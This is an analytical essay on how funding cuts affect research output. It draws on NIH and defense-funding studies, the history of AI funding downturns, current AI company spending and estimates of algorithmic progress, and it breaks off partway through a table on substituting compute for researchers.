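In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied large but temporary funding cuts. They looked for narrow federal research programs, such as the one for cardiovascular disease, whose total funding fell by at least 40% and later recovered. They then followed researchers at 22 universities who had been working in those fields and compared them with people whose fields had no such cut. The data cover about 18,000 people, including students and staff, from 2001 to 2017.

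Researchers in the affected fields published about 15% fewer papers. The missing papers were mostly basic research and work that would have attracted many citations. The researchers' chance of founding a high-technology company fell by about 80%, mainly because graduate students and postdocs stopped founding them. Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents drew few citations and more often belonged to private companies.

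The patents seem to result from a change of funder. In fields that had any private funding, researchers' private money rose by 29% after the cuts. Companies usually want rights to the results, while federal grants leave scientists free to publish them or start a business. Over 40% of the patents owned by private companies went to a company that had been paying for the research. Researchers' total funding still fell by 14%.

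A 14% fall in funding came with a 15% fall in papers, an elasticity of about 1. That is much higher than most estimates of how much extra money adds to a scientist's output. Losing money may well reduce output more than gaining the same amount raises it, as one would expect from adjustment costs. But researchers who take company money may also publish less of what they discover. If so, the fall in papers overstates the fall in research, although it correctly measures the loss to everyone outside the company.

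Individual researchers' funding also stayed lower for years after federal funding for the field recovered. The effects were concentrated among researchers who had not recently won a grant and so needed new money when it was scarcest.

Larger and longer cuts have had similar effects. After the Second World War, the US Department of Defense was a leading funder of university research, and the most important one in engineering and the physical sciences. Under political pressure, it cut this funding by nearly two thirds between 1970 and the mid-1970s, and never fully restored it. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, found that after the cuts, universities had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Early-career scientists with defense funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, often for industry.

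Some of those who left began to patent more. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defense patents that drew on science rose at first and then declined for a long time. In both studies, early patent counts can mislead someone evaluating the cuts. Patents may rise in the first years after a cut because scientists who used to publish now work for companies on existing ideas. They fall later, when the basic research that would have supplied the next ideas is missing.

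Both results also matter for the earlier forecast for a 10% cut in civilian research, which assumed that a cut does as much harm as an equal increase does good. That assumption may hold for a gradual cut, since laboratories can shrink by not replacing people who retire or graduate. But a sudden cut would probably do more harm than forecast, at least for the first several years.

### The American terminations of 2025

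Recent funding cuts in the United States have been harsher. By May 2025 the government had reportedly terminated more than 2,100 NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion, according to *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, a report by the Washington think tank ITIF. Universities responded by pausing hiring, delaying clinical trials and closing or shrinking laboratories.

Congress kept NIH's budget roughly level in 2026, so annual totals alone don't show how American medical research was disrupted. The $9.5 billion equals a fifth of a year's budget, but grants run for several years, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of a year's research stopped.

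In the study of delayed grants, laboratories with a single grant lost one extra person for every four interruptions. If each termination did as much harm, 2,100 terminations would push about 500 people out of the US workforce. The true figure could be much higher, because the delayed grants were eventually renewed, while these were terminated. Laboratories that had several grants and lost only one would lower it. Other laboratories usually take on some of the people who leave, as one laboratory head told Tham and colleagues, but they are less able to do so when thousands of grants end within a few months.

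ITIF also cites modeling studies in which a lasting 10% cut in NIH funding reduces the number of new drugs by 4.5%, or about two a year. That implies an elasticity of 0.45, almost the same as the 0.44 for private patents in NIH's lucky and unlucky research areas. This estimate is for a permanently smaller budget, so it shouldn't be applied to the terminations, which left the budget about the same size but changed who could rely on it.

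### A steady budget against a boom and a bust

Suppose two funders each spend $120 million over 12 years, and a researcher costs $100,000 a year. The steady funder spends $10 million every year, which employs 100 people throughout and gets 1,200 researcher-years. The unsteady funder spends $10 million a year for the first four years, $15 million for the next four, and $5 million for the last four.

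If people were interchangeable and always available, the unsteady funder would also get 1,200 researcher-years. Three modest assumptions lower that total. First, competition for staff raises pay by 5% during the boom, so the funder can employ 143 people instead of 150. Second, each of the 43 newcomers does half a year less research than an experienced colleague while learning the job. Third, when funding falls, 93 people leave, and each abandons half a year of work that nobody finishes.

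| Cost | Researcher-years lost |
|---|---|
| Higher pay during the boom | 29 |
| Training newcomers | 21 |
| Unfinished work | 46 |
| Total over 12 years | 96 |

The unsteady funder gets 1,104 effective researcher-years, 8% fewer than the steady funder gets for the same money. If its budget then returns to $10 million, it also loses another 25 researcher-years to hiring and training 50 more people, while the steady funder still has its original team.

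Diminishing returns alone would matter much less. With a λ of 0.75 and no adjustment costs, the uneven budget would reduce progress by under 2%, because the progress gained from extra researchers in the boom nearly offsets the progress lost from having fewer in the bust. When adjustment costs are included, the total reduction is about 7%.

The assumptions are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If pay doesn't rise and nobody leaves work unfinished, the loss is 2%. If pay rises 10%, newcomers lose a full year to training and each person who leaves abandons a full year's work, the loss is 15%. Fields that rely on rare skills and long experiments will be near the top of that range, and fields that hire people with widely available skills for short projects will be near the bottom. The calculation leaves out any effect on the choice of projects, which could matter more than the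 lost time if breakthroughs account for most of a field's value.

The loss is easy to miss because it appears late. At the end of year 8, even after counting the unfinished work, the unsteady funder has 904 effective researcher-years and the steady one has 800. The two are even around year 10, and the steady funder finishes 96 effective researcher-years ahead. A funder who needs an answer by year 8 could reasonably choose the boom and accept the waste, as governments do in wartime.

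## What earlier cuts to AI funding did to AI research

Governments and companies have cut AI funding several times since the 1960s, and researchers call the worst of the resulting downturns AI winters. These downturns are mixed evidence that AI progress stops when funding does, though many accounts treat them as proof. In the 1970s the leading American laboratories kept most of their funding, and in the 1980s enthusiasm for AI began to fade while federal spending on it was still growing.

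### Machine translation after 1966

The American military was an early funder of machine translation. By 1964 sponsors were worried about slow progress, so the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA backed a committee, ALPAC, to review the field. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The committee expected no useful system soon and recommended better tools for human translators instead.

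Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the cut ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and made an interest in the subject almost shameful. Hutchins's broader history, *Machine Translation*, puts the gap in most research funding at about a decade, with a revival in the 1980s.

One of the translation methods that eventually worked came from speech recognition. In the late 1980s IBM adapted that field's statistical techniques, in which a program learns from a large collection of text instead of following rules written by linguists. *Between the Booms*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, explains that IBM's speech group found its best training text in 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed for its defense in an antitrust case. In 1966 such collections were rare and computers were too slow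 to make much use of them. Steady funding for translation would probably not have produced the statistical method twenty years sooner, though it might have left more people ready to take it up.

### British AI after the Lighthill report

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote in his reply to Lighthill, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, that the council wanted help deciding on grant applications. Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with AI, and he spent 39 working days on the review.

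Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and of computer studies of the brain. He opposed the attempt to join the two in a general science of intelligent machines, which largely meant building robots. He also thought faster computers would not rescue some disappointing work, such as theorem-proving programs. If a program has ten options at each step, a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead.

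Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered Lighthill's review from the start. Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), writing that the council wanted a reason to stop funding the country's most important AI laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Other departments at Edinburgh had heavy teaching duties and resented how little teaching the AI researchers did.

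Michie lost influence, but AI research at Edinburgh continued. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, received a PhD in AI there in 1978. In 1982 Lighthill said that the reorganization after the report had greatly helped the university's AI work. But he had an interest in thinking so, and another review that year recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests they had become inadequate. In the 1980s the government put new money into computing through its Alvey program.

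### American defense funding in the 1970s

From the 1960s, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) provided most of the American money for AI. At first it asked for little in return. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the agency's Project MAC at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. During the Vietnam War, Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. The National Research Council dates the restriction to 1969, while Haigh describes a 1973 law that applied specifically to ARPA.

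Some military support for basic research fell quickly as a result, but the three leading AI centers, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, lost very little of their ARPA money. ARPA did demand more reports and more practical results. It also moved money out of robotics after the Lighthill report and an American review that raised some of the same questions. That hurt SRI, a Californian research institute that had built the mobile robot Shakey.

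Interest in AI kept growing. Membership in the AI group of the main American computing society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year. Joining a group isn't the same as doing research, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. Haigh suggests that any slowdown hit the elite laboratories hardest, and that people from those laboratories later wrote the memoirs.

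Speech recognition research did clearly lose funding. In 1971 ARPA began spending $3 million a year to develop programs that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. After five years, Carnegie Mellon's program, Harpy, came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled beforehand exactly how to test the programs, and some of the agency's managers thought the effort had failed. ARPA canceled a planned second five-year phase and didn't fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984.

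IBM continued to work on speech recognition, and in 1975 it was joined by James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon. The Bakers later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 launched a program that could transcribe continuous speech on a personal computer. The National Research Council points out that this leading commercial product grew directly out of the research that ARPA had stopped funding two decades earlier.

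### The boom and bust of the 1980s

The next boom centered on expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to work out which parts each customer's order needed. DEC said that this system and a related one together saved it more than $40 million a year.

Fear of Japan also brought in public money. In 1982 the Japanese industry ministry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers designed for logical reasoning. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and its staff at about 100 young engineers. The following year DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Figures from the National Research Council show how quickly federal spending on AI research grew:

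| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Excluding Strategic Computing | 57 | 94 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| DARPA's basic AI research | 22 | 34 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

DARPA promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. Unlike Apollo, which relied on established science, these projects needed fundamental advances that nobody could schedule, and contractors struggled to meet their milestones. DARPA dropped the vehicle at the end of 1987. Disappointing results may not have been the only reason. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, also mentions federal budget cuts, and the agency's computing office had changed directors that November, according to the chronology in Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA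 then shifted its attention to high-performance computing for science. Its basic research budget for information sciences, which included some AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

Meanwhile the commercial market for AI collapsed. Companies had bought expert systems to save on scarce specialists, but then had to hire new ones to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. Few companies could afford as many, partly because the boom had raised the pay of AI specialists, much as defense spending had raised that of physicists. Some start-ups sold computers built to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI, and lost their market when cheaper general-purpose workstations improved. Investors stopped backing new AI companies as sales fell.

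The Fifth Generation project ran for 11 years and produced five models of parallel computer, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Critics call it a failure because it had no commercial success. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) replies that the project's purpose was basic research for the international community.

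Much AI work continued through the bust. Companies kept using rule-based programs, often under names such as "business logic". US patents in AI, expert systems and neural networks rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996, although changes in patent rules probably account for part of the increase. University courses also continued, but attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999. Grants became harder to win, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs, the same groups that leave when NIH grants arrive late. AI funding and publications kept rising in South Korea, so the downturn wasn't worldwide.

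### Did the money or the progress go first?

In most of these episodes, disappointing results came before the funding cuts, which suggests that slow progress led to the cuts rather than the reverse. ALPAC and Lighthill criticized work from years when funding was generous. Conference attendance peaked in 1986, but federal spending on AI rose until at least 1988, so a federal cut can't have started the decline in attendance. Attendance is a better measure of enthusiasm than of progress, but customers also discovered technical weaknesses in expert systems before the money ran out.

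Disappointing results before a cut don't prove that they caused it, because a funder that wants to make a cut can usually find some. A natural experiment would be better evidence. The restrictions that Congress placed on military research look like one because they had more to do with the Vietnam War than with AI, but the main AI laboratories lost too little money for the effect to show. The British cut may be more useful because local quarrels helped to cause it. A researcher could compare British AI with AI in countries that made no such cut, using yearly staff counts and a consistent measure of results from about 1965 to 1985, but histories of the period contain mostly anecdotes and membership figures.

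The Fifth Generation project had a decade of steady funding, but its approach didn't take over computing. Cyc, an American project, began in the 1980s to give computers common sense by writing down everyday facts. It has continued for four decades and accumulated some 30 million rules, but it never achieved what its founder hoped for. More money would probably not have saved these approaches. Speech recognition better illustrates how cuts can do harm, because the statistical method worked and IBM was one of very few organizations still paying for that kind of research. If IBM had stopped as well, usable products would probably have come later.

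Most likely, disappointing results caused most of the cuts, and the cuts then slowed research further, mainly by keeping new people out. Nobody has measured how much the cuts slowed research. The dispute over Harpy also shows that funders can conclude that research is progressing poorly when the problem is how progress was measured.

### Hardware that other customers paid for

Computers kept getting cheaper during the AI downturns because businesses, governments and households bought them for other purposes. Public money for computing in general also kept growing. Federal funding for computer science research rose from less than $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, according to the National Research Council.

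Cheaper hardware can quickly make up for a cut to a laboratory's compute budget, but it doesn't help the laboratory pay the people it has lost. Suppose the compute budget is cut in half while the cost of an operation halves every two years. After two years the laboratory can buy as much compute as before the cut, and after four years it can buy twice as much.

The Bakers' early program at IBM took about an hour on a large computer to decode one spoken sentence, but their 1997 product ran on an ordinary PC. Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units, benefited even more from faster computers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential method for training networks with several layers. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose about 8,000-fold between 1986 and 2012. In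 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Hinton and two students, won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin. It ran on graphics chips, which had been developed largely for video games.

### Small grants for neural networks

By the late 1970s most computer scientists considered neural networks discredited, but research continued in psychology and engineering departments. In the 1980s Bell Labs began work on a network that read handwritten digits, and the network went into commercial check-reading machines in 1996. Hinton has said he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship. He also objected to American computer scientists' involvement in missile defense.

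According to CIFAR (2024), Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the institute to start a program on neural computation in 2004. The program reportedly received about $10 million over ten years. Hinton directed it until 2013, and CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025.

This was about $1 million a year, a hundredth of what DARPA had planned to spend each year on Strategic Computing. The Canadian money covered only a small part of the cost, since universities paid professors' salaries and other markets paid for better chips, so the comparison doesn't show that it was a hundred times as effective. The program probably contributed most by keeping a scattered group of researchers in contact for much longer than an ordinary grant lasts.

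Neural networks would probably have survived without the program. Groups in New York and in Lugano, Switzerland, also made important advances, and the field had held its own annual conference since 1987. The program is famous because its subject succeeded, while few people remember the small, long-term grants for ideas that failed. Larger budgets didn't guarantee success either. According to Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*, an encyclopedia article, Japan followed the Fifth Generation project with a neural-network project of similar size. The breakthrough of 2012 came from Toronto instead.

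### How the present differs

Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so vulnerable to its funders: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed expensive computers, and they had no commercial products to attract other sponsors. AI companies now have customers who can keep paying when investors lose interest. But a small number of companies again do most of the leading work, and their computers are more expensive than ever. Expert systems also suggest that early sales are a poor guide to later sales, because many customers stopped using them once they knew what the systems cost to maintain.

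Companies and their investors now pay for most AI development. In the past, the US government supplied the vast majority of funding for university computing research, according to the National Research Council, so one critical report could do great damage. No committee could cut off companies' funding the way ALPAC cut off funding for machine translation, but investors can lose confidence at the same time, as the backers of AI start-ups did when the expert-systems market collapsed.

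Each of the biggest AI developers also now spends more in a year than DARPA planned to spend on Strategic Computing in ten years, so even a 90% cut would leave the industry with much more money than the field had in the 1980s. Progress could still be slow, because if ideas get harder to find, the same rate of improvement takes much more effort now than it did then.

Hardware improvements may do less to sustain AI research in the next downturn than they did in earlier ones. AI researchers used to benefit from chips that other customers paid for, but the leading developers now depend on chips designed for AI. If they bought fewer, chip makers would have less money and less reason to improve them. Sales of phones and ordinary computers would still pay for some advances in manufacturing. The closest precedent is the collapse of the Lisp machine companies, but their customers could switch to cheaper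 general-purpose workstations that kept improving. Developers who train the largest models have no comparable substitute today.

### What so few cases can support

The episodes are few, and too closely connected to count as separate experiments. The Lighthill report influenced American funders, fear of the Fifth Generation project helped DARPA sell Strategic Computing to Congress, and that initiative drew investors into expert systems and Lisp machines. There are also no consistent yearly figures for research effort or the level of knowledge in AI, so nobody can calculate an elasticity for the period.

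A funding cut can set back one line of research in one country for a decade or more, as happened to machine translation in the United States. But several lines of AI research kept advancing through every downturn, so past cuts haven't stopped the field as a whole. Neural network researchers relied on decades of hardware investment that AI budgets didn't have to cover, so their success doesn't show that AI needs little money.

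In each downturn, another funder kept paying for at least part of the work. IBM continued its speech recognition research, CIFAR supported neural networks, and South Korea increased its AI funding. If all the leading AI companies cut their spending at once, no other funder might be large enough to replace them, and the earlier downturns don't show what would happen in that case.

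## What money buys in AI research today

OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, a little more than half of it on research and development. The rest went to marketing, administration and running its models for customers. A fall in AI spending could therefore slow research a lot or very little, depending on what companies cut and how well researchers can manage with less computing.

### Where the money goes

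The OpenAI figures come from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), which draws on the company's audited accounts. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, has published a similar breakdown for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Company and period | Total spending | Computing for research | Serving customers | Staff, data, marketing and other |
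|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34.0 billion | 31% | 22% | 47% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 43% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 38% |

The figure for OpenAI's research computing includes only what it paid Microsoft, so the true share may be higher. The figures for Anthropic are based on press reports from late in the year.

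MiniMax and Z.ai both report staff costs separately. MiniMax spent about three times as much on research computing as on all its employees, and Z.ai spent about two and a half times as much.

Research computing includes training compute, which goes into the models a company releases, and experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas. Companies rarely publish the split. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a news report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024. If the same ratio held in 2025, about $2.6 billion of the $10.6 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research computing went to experiments. But the ratio comes from one company in one year, and a company might count a large run as training even if it never released the model.

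Spending on data is even harder to find in the accounts. Anson Ho writes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for Epoch AI, that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error. Surge AI, which sells training data made by human experts, had more than $1 billion in revenue as of August 2025.

### How fast spending is growing

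Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

These growth rates cover both research and serving customers. OpenAI's accounts separate the two. Its research and development spending grew 2.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, while its cost of serving customers grew 2.8-fold.

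We can only estimate a range for Anthropic's spending on research computing in 2026. In 2025, serving customers cost about 60% of revenue. At that rate, it would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company spent only $9.9 billion on all compute and infrastructure, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile based partly on the company's filings, so the share must have fallen. If it fell to 50%, about $1.4 billion was left for research that quarter, and if it fell to 30%, about $4.8 billion. Compared with the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing in all of 2025, the yearly rate would be about a third higher in the first case and more than four times as high in the second.

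Some of the money also went to higher prices. Anthropic attributed its lower profit margin that quarter mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute that cost more than usual.

### Software progress and effective compute

Money spent on training compute buys larger training runs. Spending on researchers, experiments and data should produce software progress, which is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability.

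Analysts use a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations. A year later, better methods need only a third as much compute for the same result, and the company trains a new model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Its effective compute is 3 × 4 × 10²⁵, or 1.2 × 10²⁶. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on 12 times the original compute.

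If software progress were tenfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would rise 40-fold a year. The difference matters most when the budget stops growing. If compute stayed at 10²⁵ operations, effective compute would still rise threefold or tenfold a year, as long as software progress didn't depend on more compute.

For some years the usual estimate was threefold, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. In the 2026 review, Ho compares it with later estimates by Scher (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and by another group that included Ho (2025), then gives a new best guess of about tenfold:

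| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher (2025) | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho (2026) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges for Scher and for Ho's 2026 guess are 80% intervals, and the others are 95% intervals. Ho's guess is meant to cover every stage of training. The other estimates mostly cover pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

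### Why the estimates differ so much

One way to measure software progress is to choose a level of capability and track how the training compute of models that reach it falls over time. Another is to fit an equation that predicts a model's capability from its training compute and release date. Both methods require a benchmark that stays useful for years and compute figures for each model, which companies often keep secret.

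With so few models, one pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240-million-fold a year (5¹²).

Fitting an equation brings other problems. Ho's earlier work assumed that all developers had equally good software on any given date. Some developers clearly have better methods than others, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value.

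Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, also inflates the measured gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. An analyst who counts only the small model's training will see a gain of more than thirtyfold, but that leaves out the cost of training the larger model.

People inside the companies may count some gains twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a skeptical 2026 analysis by Steven Byrnes, gives an example of what such a figure might include. A company runs its chips at 60% of their top speed. When it buys more chips, problems connecting them lower the speed to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The engineers could fairly call this a 1.5-fold improvement.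 But an outsider who assumed the usual 60% has already counted the new chips in full, and would be wrong to multiply by 1.5 again.

Byrnes also checks the estimates against GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. A recent program, nanochat, matches it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes roughly sixfold of that to cheaper hardware, which leaves a hundredfold gain from software and data over seven years. That is 1.9-fold a year, well below threefold, let alone tenfold. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and software may have improved much more for large models.

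### Gains that grow with scale

A tenfold gain every year would compound to a millionfold gain over six years, roughly the time between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds it hard to see how differences between the two models' designs could explain a gain that large. Better data may explain part of it, and a few old ideas may also have become more valuable as training runs grew.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and undid later improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate results implied that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the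 older design that Transformers replaced after 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. As the target accuracy rose, the modern Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. In an earlier version of the paper, the advantage was 6.3-fold with 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold with 3 × 10¹⁶, so thirty times as much compute roughly quadrupled it. The later refinements to the Transformer gave about the same gain at every size.

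Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much each change contributed:

| Change | Fall in compute needed | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

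The total gain was about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 2.8-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for the same period. The two largest changes together account for 88% of the gain, calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply. The change in the balance between model size and training text dates from 2022, when researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

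The extrapolation is long. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 figure is more than 100,000 times larger. Small errors in the trend add up over that range. If the Transformer's advantage grew a quarter more slowly on a logarithmic scale, a hundredfold increase would shrink to about 32-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried errors of that size in both directions and still found that the two big changes accounted for most of the gain. But the comparison may be unfair to LSTMs, because nobody has spent years learning to train large ones, as many people have with Transformers.

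If the trend holds, it changes what "software progress" means. Suppose a developer adopts a modern Transformer, never improves it, and trains with more compute each year. Its software would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. In the earlier example, a company that froze its compute kept its threefold software progress. If much of that progress came from using an old idea at ever larger scale, the freeze would stop that part too.

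### What a breakthrough costs

Thinking up a new training method may take only a researcher's time, but testing it can be expensive if the benefit appears only in large models. Suppose a company has 100 ideas, a small test costs $10,000 and a large one costs $10 million. If small tests reliably predict which ideas work best at larger scale, the company can test all 100 for $1 million and confirm the best three for another $30 million. If the ranking changes completely at larger scale, finding the best idea could take 100 large tests and cost $1 billion.

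Small tests seem to mislead people. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory without much compute would discard those methods.

The Transformer fits this account only in part. Even in the smallest experiments, a modern Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, though later refinements account for some of that gain. A laboratory with a modest budget could have seen that the design was promising, but not that its advantage would grow to hundreds of times at larger scales. Ho and colleagues had used a single average figure for models of all sizes and estimated the Transformer's gain at about sevenfold, worth nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.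 They noted that this could be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute. The discovery may therefore have been fairly cheap, with most of its value depending on what companies spent afterwards.

The rule for balancing model size and data is a better example of an idea that was expensive to test. The old and new rules differ only in a ratio and give similar results at small scale. Researchers got the ratio wrong in 2020 partly because their experiments were small. Byrnes suggests the correction took two years because it made little difference until training runs became huge and finding it required many large runs.

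Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, also depended on earlier spending. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and gets a reward when it succeeds. A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 0.6% chance of including a success, compared with 96% if it solves the problem 5% of the time. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work once ordinary language models were good enough to earn some reward. The same training would probably have achieved little with GPT-2, so the cost of developing reasoning models includes years of spending on better base models.

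Once those models existed, developers could make large gains without a bigger base model. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI and the chip industry, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from later stages of training. Analyses in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and that reasoning was as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Reasoning models use more compute to answer each question, and OpenAI greatly increased the compute it used for reinforcement learning. But the episode shows that a developer can sometimes advance quickly by moving compute to a new use.

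Imitating a breakthrough costs less than making one. DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, using less training compute, and may have distilled some of its ability from other companies' models. Followers also don't pay for the leaders' failed ideas. If the leading companies spent less, their followers might keep improving for a while by catching up, but they would have fewer new breakthroughs to copy.

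### The case for better data

Much of what analysts call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Developers used to train on loosely filtered web pages. They now select text far more carefully, pay experts to write examples, and have AI models produce more. Ho also points out that capabilities improved during the year before the review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

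Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), by Patel and Han, describes a direct test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (a model's design and training settings) and one public collection of text. They trained small models on the different combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

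Multiplying those figures gives a 44-fold gain. But when Patel and Han changed both the recipe and the data from the 2019 versions to the 2025 ones, the gain was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, separate gains add up to less than expected.

The two sets of experiments don't necessarily conflict. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. The Transformer may have made the largest difference over the whole period, while data may have mattered more since it was introduced.

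Data quality may also matter less for the largest models. Poor text crowds out good text in a small model because its capacity is limited, while a large model can absorb more of both and needs so much text that strict filtering would leave too little. Patel and Han add that much work on model design is meant to keep huge training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. Most of the collections they tested came from the same archive of web pages, so the gains from better filtering must eventually run out.

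If progress comes mainly from data, developers could keep improving their models for some time without larger training runs. They would still need money, because testing a new filter means training models on the filtered text, and producing synthetic data means running other models, often larger ones.

### Can researchers replace compute?

A company that loses half its compute might keep up its pace by hiring more researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a company can largely make up for less of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole effort.

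Whitfill and Wu combine research compute *K* and researchers *L* into a single quantity of research effort:

S = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) sets the relative importance of compute. Giving both inputs equal weight and starting each at 1 shows how much depends on σ:

| Change | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0.5 | σ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
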